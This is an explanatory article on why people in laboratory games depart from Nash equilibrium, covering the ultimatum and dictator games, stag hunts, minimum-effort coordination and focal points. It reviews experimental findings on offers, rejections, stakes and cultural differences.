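# Why people depart from Nash equilibrium in experimental games, and the role of emotion

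## What does Nash equilibrium predict, and what counts as a departure from it?

Experimental games are short, rule-bound interactions that economists and psychologists have people play for real money, to compare what the players do with what game theory predicts. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own. In the laboratory, people often do something else. They turn down money in bargaining games when the offer looks stingy, and they sometimes fail to make matching choices in games where everyone would do well by matching. Researchers have explained such behaviour by mistakes and limited reasoning, by concern for fairness, and by emotions such as anger. They use the word "departure" for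 at least three different things, so testing these explanations against each other requires some care about which one is meant.

### Strategies and best replies

Suppose two players play an ultimatum game once over 10 units of money, and both know the rules. The proposer offers the responder a whole number of units from 0 to 10. If the responder accepts, the responder gets the offer and the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder rejects, both get nothing.

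A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every possible outcome. The payoff is a number representing how much the player values that outcome. For now, it is simply the money. A strategy is a complete plan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* calls a "program of play", covering everything the other players might do. The proposer's strategy is a single number, but the responder's is a list of eleven answers, one for each possible offer. There are 2,048 such lists, most of them odd (accept 3, reject 7). The ones that matter here are thresholds, such as "reject anything below 5 and accept the rest".

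A best reply is a strategy that does at least as well as any other the player could choose, given what everyone else is doing. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies that are all best replies to one another. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe it as a set of strategies that nobody would want to reconsider if all the players announced theirs at the same moment.

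Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. He noted that in a two-person game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. In other games, payoffs can differ between equilibria, which matters for experiments.

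### The empty threat in the ultimatum game

If the responder plans to reject any offer below 5 and the proposer offers 5, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only their own. The proposer gets 5. Offering more would leave the proposer with less, and offering less would lead to a rejection and a payoff of nothing, so 5 is a best reply. The responder also gets 5 and would get nothing by rejecting the offer. Changing the plan for smaller offers would not affect the responder's payoff, because the proposer is offering 5.

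The same argument works for any other threshold, such as 1, 8 or 10, paired with an offer that just meets it, so every possible division of the money is a Nash equilibrium outcome. There is also an equilibrium without a deal, in which the responder plans to reject everything and the proposer, expecting this, offers 0. Nash equilibrium alone therefore rules out very little about how two people will split 10 units.

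The threat to "reject anything below 5" works only because the responder never has to carry it out. If the proposer offered 3 anyway, the responder would have to choose between 3 and nothing, and with money as the payoff, rejecting would not be a best reply. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain best replies at every point the game could reach, including points that play never reaches, and this rules out empty threats. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965, and his *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* gave it its present name.

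We find the subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction, which means reasoning backwards from the last move. The responder moves last and should accept any positive offer, but is indifferent about an offer of 0. The proposer therefore offers 0 if the responder would accept it and 1 otherwise, so the responder gets at most one unit out of ten. In experiments, proposers usually offer a good deal more than this, and responders often refuse small offers. When people write that ultimatum experiments contradict game theory, they nearly always mean that the results contradict the subgame-perfect prediction.

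Selten also points out in his abstract that subgame perfection does not show up in the normal form, the table that lists every complete strategy and what each combination pays. Against an offer of 5, "reject anything below 5" and "accept everything" earn the responder the same amount, and the table cannot show that the first is a bluff. Whether people see a game as a table or as a tree of successive moves seems to affect how they play. In a 1994 experiment by Schotter and colleagues, described in *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011), players were much more likely to make or fear empty threats in a simple two-stage game when they saw it as a table than when they saw it as a tree. The effect weakened or vanished in more complicated games.

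### The stag hunt

In the ultimatum game, players move in sequence and have conflicting interests over money. A coordination game has several equilibria, and players do well by matching each other's choices. The best-known two-player example is the stag hunt, in which each player chooses whether to hunt stag or hare without seeing the other's choice. Two players can catch a stag together, but a player who hunts stag alone catches nothing, while either can catch a hare alone.

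| Your choice | The other chooses stag | The other chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | You get 4 | You get 0 |
| Hare | You get 3 | You get 3 |

Your best reply is stag if the other player hunts stag, since 4 beats 3, and hare if they hunt hare, since 3 beats 0. So there are two equilibria in pure strategies (strategies without randomising), one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Subgame perfection doesn't help choose between them, because neither player sees the other's move before making their own, so there is no threat to examine.

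There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player hunts stag with probability 3/4. If the other player hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* units on average and hunting hare yields 3 for certain, so the two are equal when *p* = 3/4. At that point neither player can gain by changing strategy, and each expects 3 units, the same as from always hunting hare. Both hunt stag 9 times in 16, both hunt hare 1 time in 16, and in the other 6 cases one player hunts stag alone and gets nothing. This equilibrium is fragile because a player who thinks the other's chance of hunting stag is even slightly above 3/4 does better to hunt stag, and one who thinks it is slightly below does better to hunt hare.

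Hunting stag makes sense only for a player who is at least 75 percent sure that the other will hunt stag too. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the chances at one half, expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and should hunt hare. Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant, because it pays both players more, and the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, because it is the better bet at even odds. In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) found that each property has its own effect on what people choose, and acknowledged that fifty years after John Harsanyi and Selten's work on choosing among equilibria, researchers still cannot predict the outcome of real coordination, even in simple cases.

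### Three things called departures

In the plainest sense, people depart from equilibrium when their choices are not best replies to each other. If one player hunts stag while the other hunts hare, each would want to switch after learning what the other did. A rejected offer of 2 in the ultimatum game is a fairly strong example. If the payoffs are money, no Nash equilibrium of any kind ends in a rejected positive offer, because the responder would have gained by accepting it. Evidence of such departures appeared almost as soon as the concept of Nash equilibrium did. Holt and Roth recount that in January 1950 the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment on what became the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would earn more if both cooperated. Players in that experiment,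 and in many later versions, often cooperated some of the time.

A mismatch of this kind doesn't mean that either player reasoned badly. A hunter who is 90 percent sure that a partner will hunt stag is right to do the same, and a partner who is only half sure is right to hunt hare. They end up out of equilibrium because their beliefs about each other did not match. A single mismatched pair is also weak evidence of a departure from equilibrium, because the mixed equilibrium produces a mismatch in 6 cases out of 16. Detecting a departure requires comparing frequencies over many pairs with the equilibrium prediction.

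Other play is called a departure even though it is an equilibrium, because it is not the equilibrium the theorist picked out. In a stag hunt, two players who both hunt hare each earn 1 unit less than if both had hunted stag, but neither can do better by switching alone. In an ultimatum game, a proposer who offers 5 to someone who would have rejected 4 is also playing a Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame-perfect one. Explaining this kind of departure means explaining how people settle on one equilibrium out of several. A single session of an ultimatum experiment can easily produce both kinds of departure, with generous offers that fit some Nash equilibrium and rejections that don't fit any.

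Some play that looks like a departure from equilibrium when only money is counted is in equilibrium once the payoffs include other things the players value. Suppose that refusing an unequal offer is worth 4.5 units to the responder, in satisfaction or in anger avoided. The responder now does better to refuse 4 but accept 5. "Reject anything below 5" is therefore a best reply at every point in the game, which makes the threat credible, and a proposer who knows this and cares only about money should offer 5. The pair of strategies that was not subgame perfect above now is, although the rules and the sums of money are the same. The stag hunt can change in the same way. A player who values the pleasure of finishing ahead at more than 1 unit will take the hare even when certain that the other is going for the stag.

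### Money on the record, utility out of sight

In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) criticizes the experimental literature on the basis of this last possibility. He distinguishes a game protocol, which consists of the rules and material rewards, from a game, which also includes the players' preferences. Experimenters know the protocol exactly because they write it, but they usually only assume the preferences.

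Weibull's example is a miniature ultimatum game in which the proposer can choose an equal split, which goes through automatically, or a 90/10 split, which the responder may accept or reject. The prediction that the proposer will choose 90/10 and the responder will accept rests on five assumptions: the responder prefers 10 to a rejection that leaves both with nothing, the responder acts on that preference, the proposer knows this or thinks it likely enough, the proposer prefers 90 to an equal split, and the proposer acts on that preference and knowledge. An equal split might mean that the proposer likes equal splits or that a greedy proposer expected a refusal, and the laboratory data look the same in both cases. Each player can strictly rank the three possible outcomes in six ways, so this protocol could be any of 36 different games. In some of them the equal split is the subgame-perfect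 outcome, and observing it would be evidence for the theory. Weibull concludes that most claims to have refuted equilibrium are premature, and that the experiments refuted the assumptions taken together.

He is right about the logic, I think most experimentalists would now grant, but the argument can prove too much.

If researchers may assign any payoffs to outcomes after seeing the choices, they can make any choice a best reply to something. Some theorists accept this and define utility as whatever a person's choices consistently make more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, under this definition, no observation could refute game theory, because it is mathematics, not a claim about people. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that this reading is conceptually impossible for games. Weibull points out that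 a player chooses only a strategy, and the outcome also depends on the other player, so choices in a game do not directly reveal how someone ranks the outcomes.

Researchers need to learn about preferences from something other than the play those preferences should explain. Weibull proposes asking people to rank the possible outcomes. Failing that, a researcher can limit payoffs to a narrow family in advance, so that some results would contradict it. In *Nash equilibrium play in preference games*, Rau (2021) first elicited players' preferences over pairs of payoffs, then examined whether they reached equilibrium more often when the prediction took those preferences into account. Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017), in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, also point out that telling players what everyone will earn does not inform them of each other's preferences.

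People may also care about how an outcome came about. Weibull notes, for example, that a person may not want to accept stolen money. He guesses that most people would choose 10 for themselves and 90 for a passive stranger over nothing for either, though many refuse the same 10 when the stranger offered it instead of an equal split. If so, the responder's last move in the game is a different decision from the same choice presented on its own, and backward induction has to use the responder's preferences in the full game.

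### What experimenters control

Experimenters cannot control what people care about, so they try to exclude as many influences as possible other than the rules and the money. They pay participants real money that depends on their choices. They keep players anonymous to one another, because knowing that the other player is a relative, rich, or a criminal could change how a player ranks the outcomes. They have people play once, or with a new stranger each round, because when the same two people play repeatedly, refusing a low offer may bring better ones later, so a rejection could make money in the long run. Economists also have a rule against deceiving participants, so they cannot invent low offers to see how responders react.

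Proposers seldom make the offers that researchers most want to see answered, so data on responses to those offers are scarce. The strategy method addresses this by asking players in advance how they would answer every possible move, then carrying out the answer that applies. Under the direct-response method, players answer only the move actually made. Selten proposed the original version of the strategy method in 1967, with a first stage in which participants played the game normally to learn it. The method can produce far more data. Brandts and Charness cite a game in which the first player could either end the game or let the second player decide, and only 5 of 66 first players let the second decide. The strategy method yielded 66 answers from second players instead of the 5 that direct response would have yielded. In an ultimatum game, it also shows the lowest offer a responder would accept,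 whereas an accepted offer of 5 shows only that this threshold is no higher than 5.

Standard theory predicts that people will make the same choices whether they react to an actual move or say in advance how they would respond to each possible move. Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods, of which 16 showed no difference, 4 showed one, and 9 were mixed. But in all five studies that allowed a comparison of punishment, people punished or rejected more when reacting to an actual move. In an ultimatum experiment by Oxoby and McLeish, responders accepted none of the actual offers of 1 or 2 out of 10, but nearly 40 percent of such offers when deciding in advance.

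Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, found the opposite. They had 156 online participants divide 50 cents, and proposers did not know which method the responder faced. Responders accepted about 20 percentage points less often under the strategy method. The sample and stakes were small, but their analysis of earlier ultimatum experiments found a gap of the same size in the same direction. The direction of the bias is therefore unsettled, at least for ultimatum games.

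Chen and Schonger explain the gap between the two methods by distinguishing money from utility. If only money counts, the methods are equivalent, because a plan for an offer that never arrives doesn't change what anyone earns. But the plan may still affect a player's utility. A responder who writes down "accept 1" has agreed to be someone who would take 1, and may mind that even if the offer turns out to be 5.

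## What do people do in ultimatum games?

The economist Werner Güth turned to the ultimatum game to study fairness with game theory. In September 1977, his first month as a professor in Cologne, the organisers of a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists gave him 1,000 German marks to run an experiment. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall that he chose the simplest bargaining model available, partly to get away from the face-to-face negotiation experiments of the time, in which looks, talk and prior acquaintance could affect the outcome. He ran the experiment with the help of two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, and the three published the results in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982).

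In an experiment described in Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, 21 pairs of players divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. Every proposer offered more than 1 mark, and the mean offer was 37 percent of the sum. The most common offer, made by 7 proposers, was exactly half. A week later, when the players had some experience, the mean fell to 32 percent and only 2 proposers offered half. Even then, offers were not close to the subgame-perfect prediction, and responders rejected 5 of the 21.

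The same paper contains a second game that readers usually skip. The first player sorts 5 black and 9 white chips into two piles, and the second player picks a pile. Every chip is worth 2 to the first player, while the second player values a black chip at 2 and a white one at 1. A first player who cares only about money, and expects the same of the other, puts the black chips in one pile and the white ones in the other. The second player then takes the black pile, worth 10, over the white one, worth 9, and the first player earns 18. The second player could punish this split by taking the white pile, which would lower their own earnings by only 1 and the first player's from 18 to 10. Eric van Damme notes in his part of *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (2014) that the selfish prediction still did much better here than in the ultimatum game. He suggests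 that it is easy to see that a lopsided ultimatum offer is unfair, whereas the chips require some arithmetic. People also divide and choose in ordinary life, and may be readier to accept the result.

### Offers and rejections

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the first one. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40 percent of the sum on average and responders reject 16 percent of offers. Responders were less willing to accept under the strategy method, and Chen and Schonger found a difference in the same direction. *Social preferences across different populations*, a 2017 conference paper by Cochard and colleagues published in 2021, collected 96 ultimatum results under stricter rules that excluded, for example, experiments with imaginary money or repeated play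 with the same partner. The mean offer was 41.5 percent, and study averages ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Lahkar and Mahanta (2025), applying evolutionary game theory to the ultimatum game, still set out to explain offers of 40 to 50 percent and rejections below 20 percent.

Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent of the money, accept less often as the offer shrinks, and rarely accept less than 20 percent. A small number also reject offers of more than half.

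The largest body of data comes from teaching. Economics instructors who use the online platform MobLab have their students play a standard ultimatum game, usually over 100 units. Between 2013 and 2017, their classes produced 10,507 decisions by proposers and as many by responders. Most of these students were not playing for money, though some instructors gave course credit, and too few instructors paid cash to show whether payment affected decisions. The results still look much like those from paid experiments. Students in introductory economics courses offered 40 percent on average. Students in game theory courses offered at least 5 percentage points less, but it is unclear from these data whether the course changed their behavior or attracted different people.

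The classroom data include enough decisions to show a jump in acceptance at the equal split that smaller experiments could not detect. In games that students played once, acceptance rose by about 16 percentage points at exactly 50. Responders also decided faster when offered 50, taking 7.1 seconds on average, against 10.7 seconds when offered 49. One unit in a hundred barely changes either player's earnings or the inequality of the split, so people seem to treat an exactly equal offer as a separate category.

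People split the money equally partly because of how experimenters hand it out. In most experiments the money is a windfall, and neither player has a better claim to it. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which players bid for the roles at auction. Proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders paid for theirs, hardly anyone then split the money equally, and responders ended up with about a third. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that framing also matters, with responders demanding significantly more when the players are dividing a loss rather than a gain.

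### Raising the stakes

Refusing $2 out of $10 means giving up very little, so experimenters tested whether people would still reject low offers when more money was at stake. The first experiments found little change. Falk lists an American experiment by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith in which 83 percent of proposers offered between 40 and 50 percent of $10, and 74 percent did so with $100. Some responders in the $100 game refused offers as high as $30. In Indonesia, Lisa Cameron raised the sum to about $100, when yearly income per person was about $670, and found that rejections did not depend on the stakes.

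A weakness of these experiments was that responders received few low offers. In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç, Gneezy, Hoffman and List addressed this by designing the game to encourage unfair offers. They worked in villages in India and varied the sum by a factor of 1,000, up to roughly a year's income. As the sum rose, proposers offered a smaller percentage but more money, and responders became less likely to reject the same percentage. According to the blog summary *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), responders still rejected more than a quarter of offers when the sum was about a month's income, but only 1 of 24 when it was a year's income.

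One rejection in 24 is compatible with a true rejection rate as high as about 20 percent, so it doesn't prove that everyone accepts at that level, but the direction is clear. When the sum was a month's income, many people turned down the share they were offered and got nothing, though even a tenth of that sum was worth about three days' income.

Pooled studies differ on whether larger stakes change behavior. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that larger sums go with smaller percentage offers and fewer rejections, while Cochard and colleagues found no significant effect on offers. Half of the experiments that Cochard and colleagues pooled used less than $12, and none used more than $700, so they provide little evidence about how people behave when a year's income is at stake.

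### Different societies

In 1991, Alvin Roth, Vesna Prasnikar, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Shmuel Zamir compared play in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo, using sums with similar purchasing power. In the first round, the most common offer in all four cities was half. By the tenth, it was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana but had dropped to 40 percent in Jerusalem, while 40 and 45 percent were tied as the most common offers in Tokyo. Responders in Jerusalem were the most willing to accept any given offer up to 60 percent, and proposers there offered the least. In classroom games played on MobLab in ten countries and regions, proposers also tend to offer less where students accept a given offer more readily, though the pattern is weaker.

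All of these players were students in industrial societies. Henrich (2000) played the game with the Machiguenga, who live in the Peruvian Amazon, and found much lower offers, which responders almost never refused. He and a group of economists and anthropologists then took the game to 15 small-scale societies. The figures below are selected from Falk's table of their results. The last column covers offers of a fifth of the sum or less.

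| Group | Mean offer | Offers rejected | Low offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 | 5 of 16 |
| Mapuche (Chile) | 34% | 2 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
| Tsimané (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Hadza, big camp (Tanzania) | 40% | 5 of 26 | 4 of 5 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 | none made |

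In Lamalera, Indonesia, the mean offer was 58 percent. Henrich and colleagues found that offers were higher in societies with more exposure to markets. Among the Hadza, the rejection of low offers varied between camps. The numbers for any one group are small, especially in the last column, but they rule out that rejecting low offers is a reflex all people share to the same degree.

Researchers disagree on whether proposers or responders differ more between countries. Oosterbeek and colleagues found differences between world regions in responders but not in proposers, while in the MobLab data offers vary a good deal and acceptance varies little. Oosterbeek's team grouped countries by continent, which may have hidden differences between proposers in neighbouring countries. In the classroom data, the lowest offers came from Spain, where every student who played was taking a game theory course.

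### Do proposers depart from equilibrium?

Offering 40 percent is far from the subgame-perfect prediction, which assumes that responders accept anything. When responders refuse low offers, a proposer who wants only money should weigh a larger share against a greater chance of getting nothing. If responders always accept an equal split of 10 units, it earns the proposer 5. An offer of *x* that responders reject with probability *r* earns the proposer (10 − *x*)(1 − *r*) on average, which is more than 5 only if *r* is below (5 − *x*)/(10 − *x*).

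| Offer | Proposer keeps, if accepted | Earns more than an equal split if rejected less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 7 | 28.6% |
| 2 | 8 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 9 | 44.4% |

Most responders in industrial societies refuse an offer of 2 out of 10, so it usually earns the proposer less than an equal split. Offers of 3 also did badly in the Pittsburgh data that Zamir (2000) discusses in *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining*. Responders accepted only 4 of the 15 offers of 300 out of 1,000 points, so the average return was 700 × 0.267, or about 187 points, compared with 500 from an accepted equal split. An offer of 4 can do slightly better than an equal split, earning nearly 6 where responders almost always accept it. Güth and Kocher accordingly put the best offer at either an equal split or about 40 percent. Offering 49 out of 100 instead of 50 is a mistake, at least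 in the classroom data. Even if responders accepted every offer of 50, a drop of 16 percentage points in acceptance would reduce the average return from 50 to about 43.

Roth and colleagues made this calculation for every offer in each of their four cities. The offer that earned most was 500 in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, 450 in Tokyo and 400 in Jerusalem. By the tenth round, it was also the most common offer in each city, or one of the two most common. A general liking for equal splits can't explain why proposers in Jerusalem and Tokyo started at half and moved down to about the most profitable offer, though it could explain the results in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana. Zamir remembers a student in Jerusalem who understood backward induction but earned less than anyone else. After the session, the student complained that the others must be stupid to turn down money and that the experimenters should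 have stopped to explain the game.

Eyal Winter and Zamir secretly added computer players to the group to test how far proposers adapt. Some of these programs offered 23 to 26 points out of 100 and accepted offers that low. In one session with 12 humans and 8 such programs, the humans' mean offer fell from 47 points in the first ten rounds to 32 in the last ten. In a session where the programs offered and demanded 46 to 49, the humans' mean offer rose from 47 to 49. Players who knew that some of their partners might be programs behaved similarly.

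The small-scale societies mostly fit this account. Machiguenga responders rejected 1 low offer in 10, well under the 37.5 percent at which an offer of 2 stops being more profitable than an even split, and proposers made low offers. Among the Hadza, people in the big camp rejected low offers more often than people in small camps, and they also offered more. The Tsimané are an exception. Responders refused none of 70 offers, including 5 low ones, yet proposers gave away 37 percent on average. The proposers may have been generous, or they may have wrongly feared rejection. Among the Orma, nobody made a low offer, so no proposer could have learned from play how responders would react to one.

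A typical proposer in an industrial society departs from the subgame-perfect equilibrium but comes close to a best reply to the responders they face. Zamir is tempted to call this a Nash equilibrium, but withdraws the suggestion because responders reject some offers, which is the clear departure from equilibrium. These rejections also explain most, but not all, of what proposers do.

To measure how much people give without fear of rejection, researchers use the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the recipient has no veto. A dictator who wanted only money would give nothing. When Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games in 1994 with real money, zero was the most common gift, though a noticeable group still gave about half. Across the 144 dictator results that Cochard and colleagues collected, the mean gift was 25 percent, against 41.5 percent in ultimatum games.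 Fear of rejection therefore seems to account for about 16 percentage points of the average ultimatum offer, and people give the other 25 even when nobody can punish them. This estimate compares different groups of people, and the 25 percent average includes many who give nothing.

The gap between the two games also depends on the country, and it is wider in rich countries, where most of the experiments took place. For the least developed countries in the sample, the same researchers estimate offers of 42 percent in the ultimatum game and 36 percent in the dictator game, a difference that is not statistically significant. For the most developed, they estimate 38 and 21 percent.

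Some of that giving may be for an audience. Falk describes an experiment by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith in which players knew that even the experimenter could not see individual choices, and about 70 percent of dictators kept everything. Cochard and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of such secrecy across studies. Proposers in ultimatum games do seem to care how an offer looks. John Kagel, Chung Kim and Donald Moser had players divide 100 points that could be worth more money to one player than to the other. When the responder did not know the exchange rates, an even split of the points could look fair while leaving the proposer with far more money. Proposers offered less whenever they thought they could get away with it.

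## What do people do in coordination games?

Unlike proposers and responders, who want different shares of the same money, players in a coordination game mostly want the same outcome, but they can still fail to reach it. In *When and Why?*, a survey of laboratory experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out that "coordination failure" can mean either that the players' choices don't match or that they match on an equilibrium that pays everyone less than another one would.

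### The minimum-effort game

The best-known example of the second failure comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They put 14 to 16 students in a group and had each choose a whole number from 1 to 7 without communicating. The number stands for effort. In a minimum-effort game, players pay for their own effort and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, as when several people write a report that cannot go out until the last section is done. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, gives the payoff, which in dollars per round was

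pay = 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number) + 0.60

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 1.40 − 0.70 + 0.60 = $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. If one player drops from 7 to 6 while the others stay at 7, that player earns $1.20 and the others earn $1.10 each, so the drop costs the player 10 cents and each of the others 20 cents. If the player drops to 1 instead, that player earns $0.70 and the others earn $0.10 each. Each step above the lowest number chosen by the others costs a player 10 cents and brings in nothing. The best reply is therefore to match that lowest number, which gives seven equilibria in pure strategies, one for each number the whole group might choose, and everyone prefers the one at 7.

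First-round choices were widely spread. Within ten rounds, 72 percent of the players had reached 1, and 1 was the most common final choice in every session. *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination* (Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel, 2002) used the same payoffs, in pesetas, with groups of seven in Barcelona, and its control groups show how choices begin to fall. About half the players chose 7 in the first round, and the average was about 5.5, but the lowest choice in a group averaged about 3. In a group with a minimum of 3, a player who chose 7 earned 50 pesetas and one who chose 3 earned 90. By the tenth round, the average choice was about 2.5.

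Play in the early rounds is out of equilibrium, because most players put in more effort than the group's minimum and would have put in less had they known what the minimum would be. Play in the last rounds is close to a Nash equilibrium. A group in which everyone chooses an effort of 1 departs only from the prediction that players will pick the equilibrium that is best for all of them.

### Strategic uncertainty

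The players understood the game well enough. In some sessions Van Huyck and colleagues made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never earn less than choosing a lower number. In the first round 84 percent chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. When the experimenters brought the cost back, the same players' choices fell again, and 84 percent of them reached 1 within five rounds.

Crawford attributes the slide to strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing what the others will do even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs. Raising your number by one step always costs 10 cents but earns you 20 cents only if everyone else goes at least that high, so it is worth doing only if you think the chance of that is more than 50 percent. With one partner, you need to be more than 50 percent sure of that person. With 14 others who decide independently, you need to be more than 95 percent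 sure of each of them, because 0.95 to the 14th power is only 0.49. These doubts are also self-confirming, because people who expect somebody in a large group to hold back will hold back too.

Pairs did much better if they stayed together. Van Huyck and colleagues gave pairs the same payoffs, and 90 percent of players with a fixed partner reached 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters formed new pairs every round, choices drifted with no clear trend. With a fixed partner, choosing 7 early may lose money at first but lead the other player to choose higher numbers later. Devetag and Ortmann describe a stag hunt experiment by Clark and Sefton that separates this motive from learning by looking only at the first round, before players had seen any results. Stag was chosen by 60 percent of players who would keep the same partner and 30 percent of those who would get a new one each round.

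Large groups can also keep choices stable when one person's low choice doesn't reduce everyone's payoff. In a later experiment by the same team, members of nine-person groups earned more when the group's median choice was higher, and earned less the further their own choice was from it. The median in each session stayed where it was in the first round. A group that started at 5 stayed at 5 and earned $1.10 each, when 7 would have paid $1.30. Everyone choosing 5 is also an equilibrium, but a lower-paying one, and the group stayed there because its first median happened to be 5. The comparison with the minimum game is imperfect because the payoff table also penalized distance from the median much more heavily, with negative payoffs for choices far from it.

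### The price of effort

In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) tested whether the cost of effort changes people's choices when the set of equilibria stays the same. They ran six sessions with 60 students in total. In each of ten rounds, a student chose any effort from 110 to 170 and then met a random partner. Each earned, in cents, the lower of the two efforts minus a cost *c* times their own effort. The cost *c* was 0.25 in half the sessions and 0.75 in the other half. For any *c* below 1, every common effort from 110 to 170 is a Nash equilibrium, and 170 is best for both players. If players only needed to find an equilibrium, changing *c* from 0.25 to 0.75 should therefore make no difference.

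Average effort started near the middle of the range in both the low-cost and high-cost sessions. Over the last three rounds, it was 159 when the cost of effort was low and 126 when it was high. By then, every choice in the low-cost sessions was above 140, and almost every choice in the high-cost sessions was below 140.

The equilibria are the same in both cases, but the losses from misjudging a partner's effort differ. With cheap effort, going 10 units above your partner loses 2.5 cents and going 10 units below loses 7.5. With expensive effort these figures swap. A player who can't tell what the partner will do should lean towards the smaller loss, which means high effort in the first case and low effort in the second. Goeree and Holt extend this to larger groups, predicting that effort should fall when the number of players times the cost of a unit of effort is more than 1, and rise when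 it is less. The cost is measured as a fraction of what an extra unit of minimum effort earns, which makes it one half in the original experiment. The product was 7 or 8 for that experiment's large groups, where effort collapsed, and 0 for the groups with free effort, where it rose to the maximum. For pairs it was exactly 1, which may be why effort drifted among those who kept changing partners. In new sessions with groups of three, effort fell where the product was 1.5 and rose where it was 0.3, though there was only one session of each.

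Most of these players did not reach the efficient equilibrium, and many did not reach any equilibrium. Choices were still scattered in the last rounds, and in two sessions that ran for 20 rounds, average effort stopped changing after round six or seven without approaching either end of the range. This pattern fits fairly well with models in which people are less likely to make a mistake the more it would reduce their payoff.

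### Focal points

Unlike the minimum-effort game, where everyone can see which equilibrium is best, a pure coordination game pays the same for every match, so the payoffs don't help players choose one. Suppose two people must each say heads or tails and win a prize if they agree. Both saying heads is an equilibrium, and so is both saying tails. Both tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, and produces a match half the time. Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people can match more often than that by looking for a focal point, an answer that stands out and that each person expects the other to expect them to choose. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) tested pure coordination games in the laboratory and found that players matched far more often than they would by chance. In the heads-or-tails game, for example, most people say heads.

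Two people who both say heads are in a Nash equilibrium. They depart only from the equilibrium in which each tosses a coin to choose, which would give them a worse result on average. The theory does not explain how they manage this, because the labels "heads" and "tails" are not part of the payoffs.

Small differences in payoffs can disrupt coordination. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs choose between X and Y. When a match on either letter paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64 percent of the time. The experimenters then made a match on X worth $5 to player 1 and $6 to player 2, and a match on Y the reverse. Most players now chose the letter that paid them more, with 67 percent of first players choosing Y and 61 percent of second players choosing X. The chance of a match fell to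 46 percent, below the 50 percent they would have had by tossing coins. Players who held out for the extra $1 and failed to match missed out on the $5 or $6 that a match would have paid them.

The instructions in Crawford and colleagues' *Web Appendix* include an imaginary choice between Chicago's Sears Tower and the AT&T Building across the street. In the equal version, each player gets $100. In the unequal version, one gets $100 and the other $110, a proportionally smaller gap. They conclude that labels lose much of their power when payoffs are even slightly unequal.

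Larger prizes might make people think more carefully. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested this in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games* with 288 students in Norwich, who each chose A or B once by putting a marked slip into an envelope. In the unequal games, a match paid one player a fifth more than the other, and the letter they matched on determined which player earned more.

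| Prize for matching | Chance of a match, equal prizes | Chance of a match, unequal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| About 50p | 75% | 50% |
| About £5 | 72% | 50% |
| About £15 | 96% | 50% |

Raising the stakes to £15 brought almost everybody to A when the prizes were equal but had no effect when they were unequal, and half the pairs in the unequal game would go home without the prize. Yet play in the unequal game looks the most like equilibrium. In its mixed equilibrium, each player chooses their own favourite 6 times in 11, so they match 49.6 percent of the time. These mismatches, like some of those in the stag hunt, therefore need not be departures from equilibrium. But with only 24 players in each role, the data can't distinguish the mixed equilibrium from people choosing blindly. Crawford and colleagues found that their players favoured their own letter more strongly than the equilibrium predicts,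 and attributed this to limited reasoning about the other player.

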